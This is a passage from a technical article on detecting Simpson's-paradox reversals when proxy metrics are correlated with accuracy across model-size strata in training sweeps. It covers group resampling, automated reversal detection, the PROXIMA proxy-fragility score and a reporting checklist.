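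The rmcorr package resamples observations within each person, which in a sweep corresponds to new runs at the same sizes. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (Robinson, 2026; not the Robinson of the 1950 census study) resamples whole groups instead. It compares survey answers written by language models with real ones, using 100 people from each of 20 countries. Robinson subtracted each country's mean before calculating correlations, then drew countries with replacement 500 times to compute intervals. Keeping each country's answers together prevented their similarity from making the intervals too narrow. Robinson notes that the intervals leave out the uncertainty from generating the answers again.

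Resampling strata works badly when there are only a few. If we draw three sizes with replacement from the nine-run grid, one draw in nine contains the same size three times, which leaves the between-stratum correlation undefined. The within-stratum correlation is −0.87 in every draw because the three sizes have the same pattern, so its interval has zero width. For results on many pretrained models, each with dozens of scores, resampling whole models is usually the right choice.

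The choice of strata needs the same discipline. Huang proves that, for data that can be divided as finely as one likes, a statistic based on group averages can be the same for every grouping only if it depends only on the overall means. The analyst therefore has to choose an axis whichever correlation coefficient they use, and the main protection is to choose it before seeing the results. A team that checks 12 groupings with independent tests at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests and would require a p-value below 0.004. Checking the reversal on new runs is more convincing.

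### Automated detection

Some methods search for reversals automatically. Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018), in *Can you Trust the Trend?*, describe an algorithm that they applied to a question-and-answer website. It examines every pair of a predictor and a grouping variable:

1. Fit a trend between predictor and outcome over all the data. Record +1 or −1 for its direction, or 0 if its p-value is above 0.05.
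2. Split the data by the grouping variable and record the direction in each group in the same way.
3. Average the group directions and flag the pair if the sign of the average differs from the overall direction.

This works on millions of answers but not on a small sweep. In the nine-run grid, the pooled trend is significant, so it counts as +1. The trend at each size has a p-value of 0.33, so all three count as 0 and the algorithm flags the grid. It would flag almost any good proxy, because three runs need a correlation above 0.997 to reach significance. Averaging the directions also hides mixed signs. Alipourfard and colleagues acknowledge that continuous axes are also difficult to bin, because narrow bins contain too little data and wide ones mix different kinds of data.

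Their mathematical analysis is more useful for sweeps. It shows that pooling can reverse a trend only if the mix of strata changes with the proxy and runs with the same proxy score have different average results in different strata. A team can rule out any axis that fails either condition. Model size meets both in the nine-run grid. Most of the high scores come from large models, and a small model with a score of 3 has 48% accuracy, while a medium model with the same score has 61%.

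Lerman proposes a shuffle test, in which the analyst shuffles the data to break the link between predictor and outcome, then looks at the trend again. If the trend remains in the shuffled data as a whole but disappears within groups, Simpson's paradox may be present. In data on online shopping, people appeared to spend more on an item the longer they had waited since their last purchase. The trend remained when the analysts shuffled the prices, because frequent buyers tend to buy cheaper things. Among people with exactly five purchases, the trend appeared in the real data but not in the shuffled data, which supported the idea that limited budgets make people wait.

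In a sweep, a permutation test would shuffle accuracies among runs of the same size. In the nine-run grid, the pooled correlation after shuffling averages 0.88, higher than the observed 0.82, so a proxy with no information beyond size would look slightly better than this one. The test shows how much of the pooled correlation comes from size, but it can't identify a reversal by itself, because a proxy that works well at every size would also keep a pooled trend after shuffling.

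Newer methods search for the groups automatically. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) repeatedly partitions the data to uncover nested reversals, but considers only two of the causal structures that can produce them. Such a search can suggest an axis to examine, which the team should then test on other runs.

### Checking a proxy's direction in each segment

Companies that test changes to a website have a similar problem with proxies. They want to know how a change affects long-term results such as purchases, but they often decide by early signals such as clicks. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, presents a check of whether such a proxy points in the same direction across segments of users. It calls a segment fragile if the change's effect on the proxy in that segment has the opposite sign to its long-term effect on all users. The score for a proxy is

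R = 0.6 × (r + 1)/2 + 0.2 × directional accuracy + 0.2 × (1 − fragility rate)

where r is the correlation between short-term and long-term effects over many experiments, and directional accuracy is the share of experiments in which the two have the same sign.

Amudala built 50 simulated experiments from nearly 14 million advertising records and 30 from a video service with 7,176 users.

| | Advertising | Video |
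|---|---|---|
| Directional accuracy of the best proxy | 100% | 97% |
| Fragility rate | 13% | 68% |
| Score R | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The high directional accuracy is weak evidence for the proxy. The long-term effect was positive in all 50 advertising experiments and in 29 of the 30 video experiments, so a company that ignored the proxy and launched every change would have done equally well. Choosing by correlation alone also led to the same proxy and the same decisions as choosing by the full score.

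The fragility rate is the more original part, but its definition departs from Simpson's paradox. If a change lowers both clicks and purchases in one segment but raises purchases overall, that segment counts as fragile, even though clicks correctly predict the drop in purchases there. Amudala defends the definition by arguing that the company makes one launch decision for everyone. But a proxy meant to guide choices within a segment should be compared with the long-term effect in that segment.

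The 68% also needs an explanation, since random signs would give about 50%. The video segments are fifths of users ranked by activity. If the ranking counts activity during the experiment, the grouping holds fixed something that the change affects, and that alone could produce opposite signs. Amudala notes that the check depends on segments chosen in advance and does not correct for testing many of them.

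The idea also applies to sweeps if one treats each change of setting as an experiment and each size as a segment. Moving from setting A to C in the nine-run grid raises the proxy by 2 and lowers accuracy by 3 points at all three sizes. A table showing whether the proxy and accuracy rose or fell at each size would show this failure of the proxy more clearly than a composite score.

### A reporting checklist

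1. State the decision the proxy is meant to inform, the axes it leaves fixed and the axis it varies.
2. List every grouping tried, and say which ones the team chose before seeing the results.
3. Plot the individual runs and mark their strata.
4. Give the pooled, between-stratum and within-stratum correlations, both slopes, and the share of each variable's variance that lies between strata.
5. Print the coefficient and number of runs for each stratum, so that readers can see mixed signs.
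6. Report the number of seeds per configuration and the spread between them.
7. Name the units that the confidence intervals resample: runs, settings, models or strata.
8. Explain which runs the analysis leaves out, and whether that rule depends on the proxy or the target.
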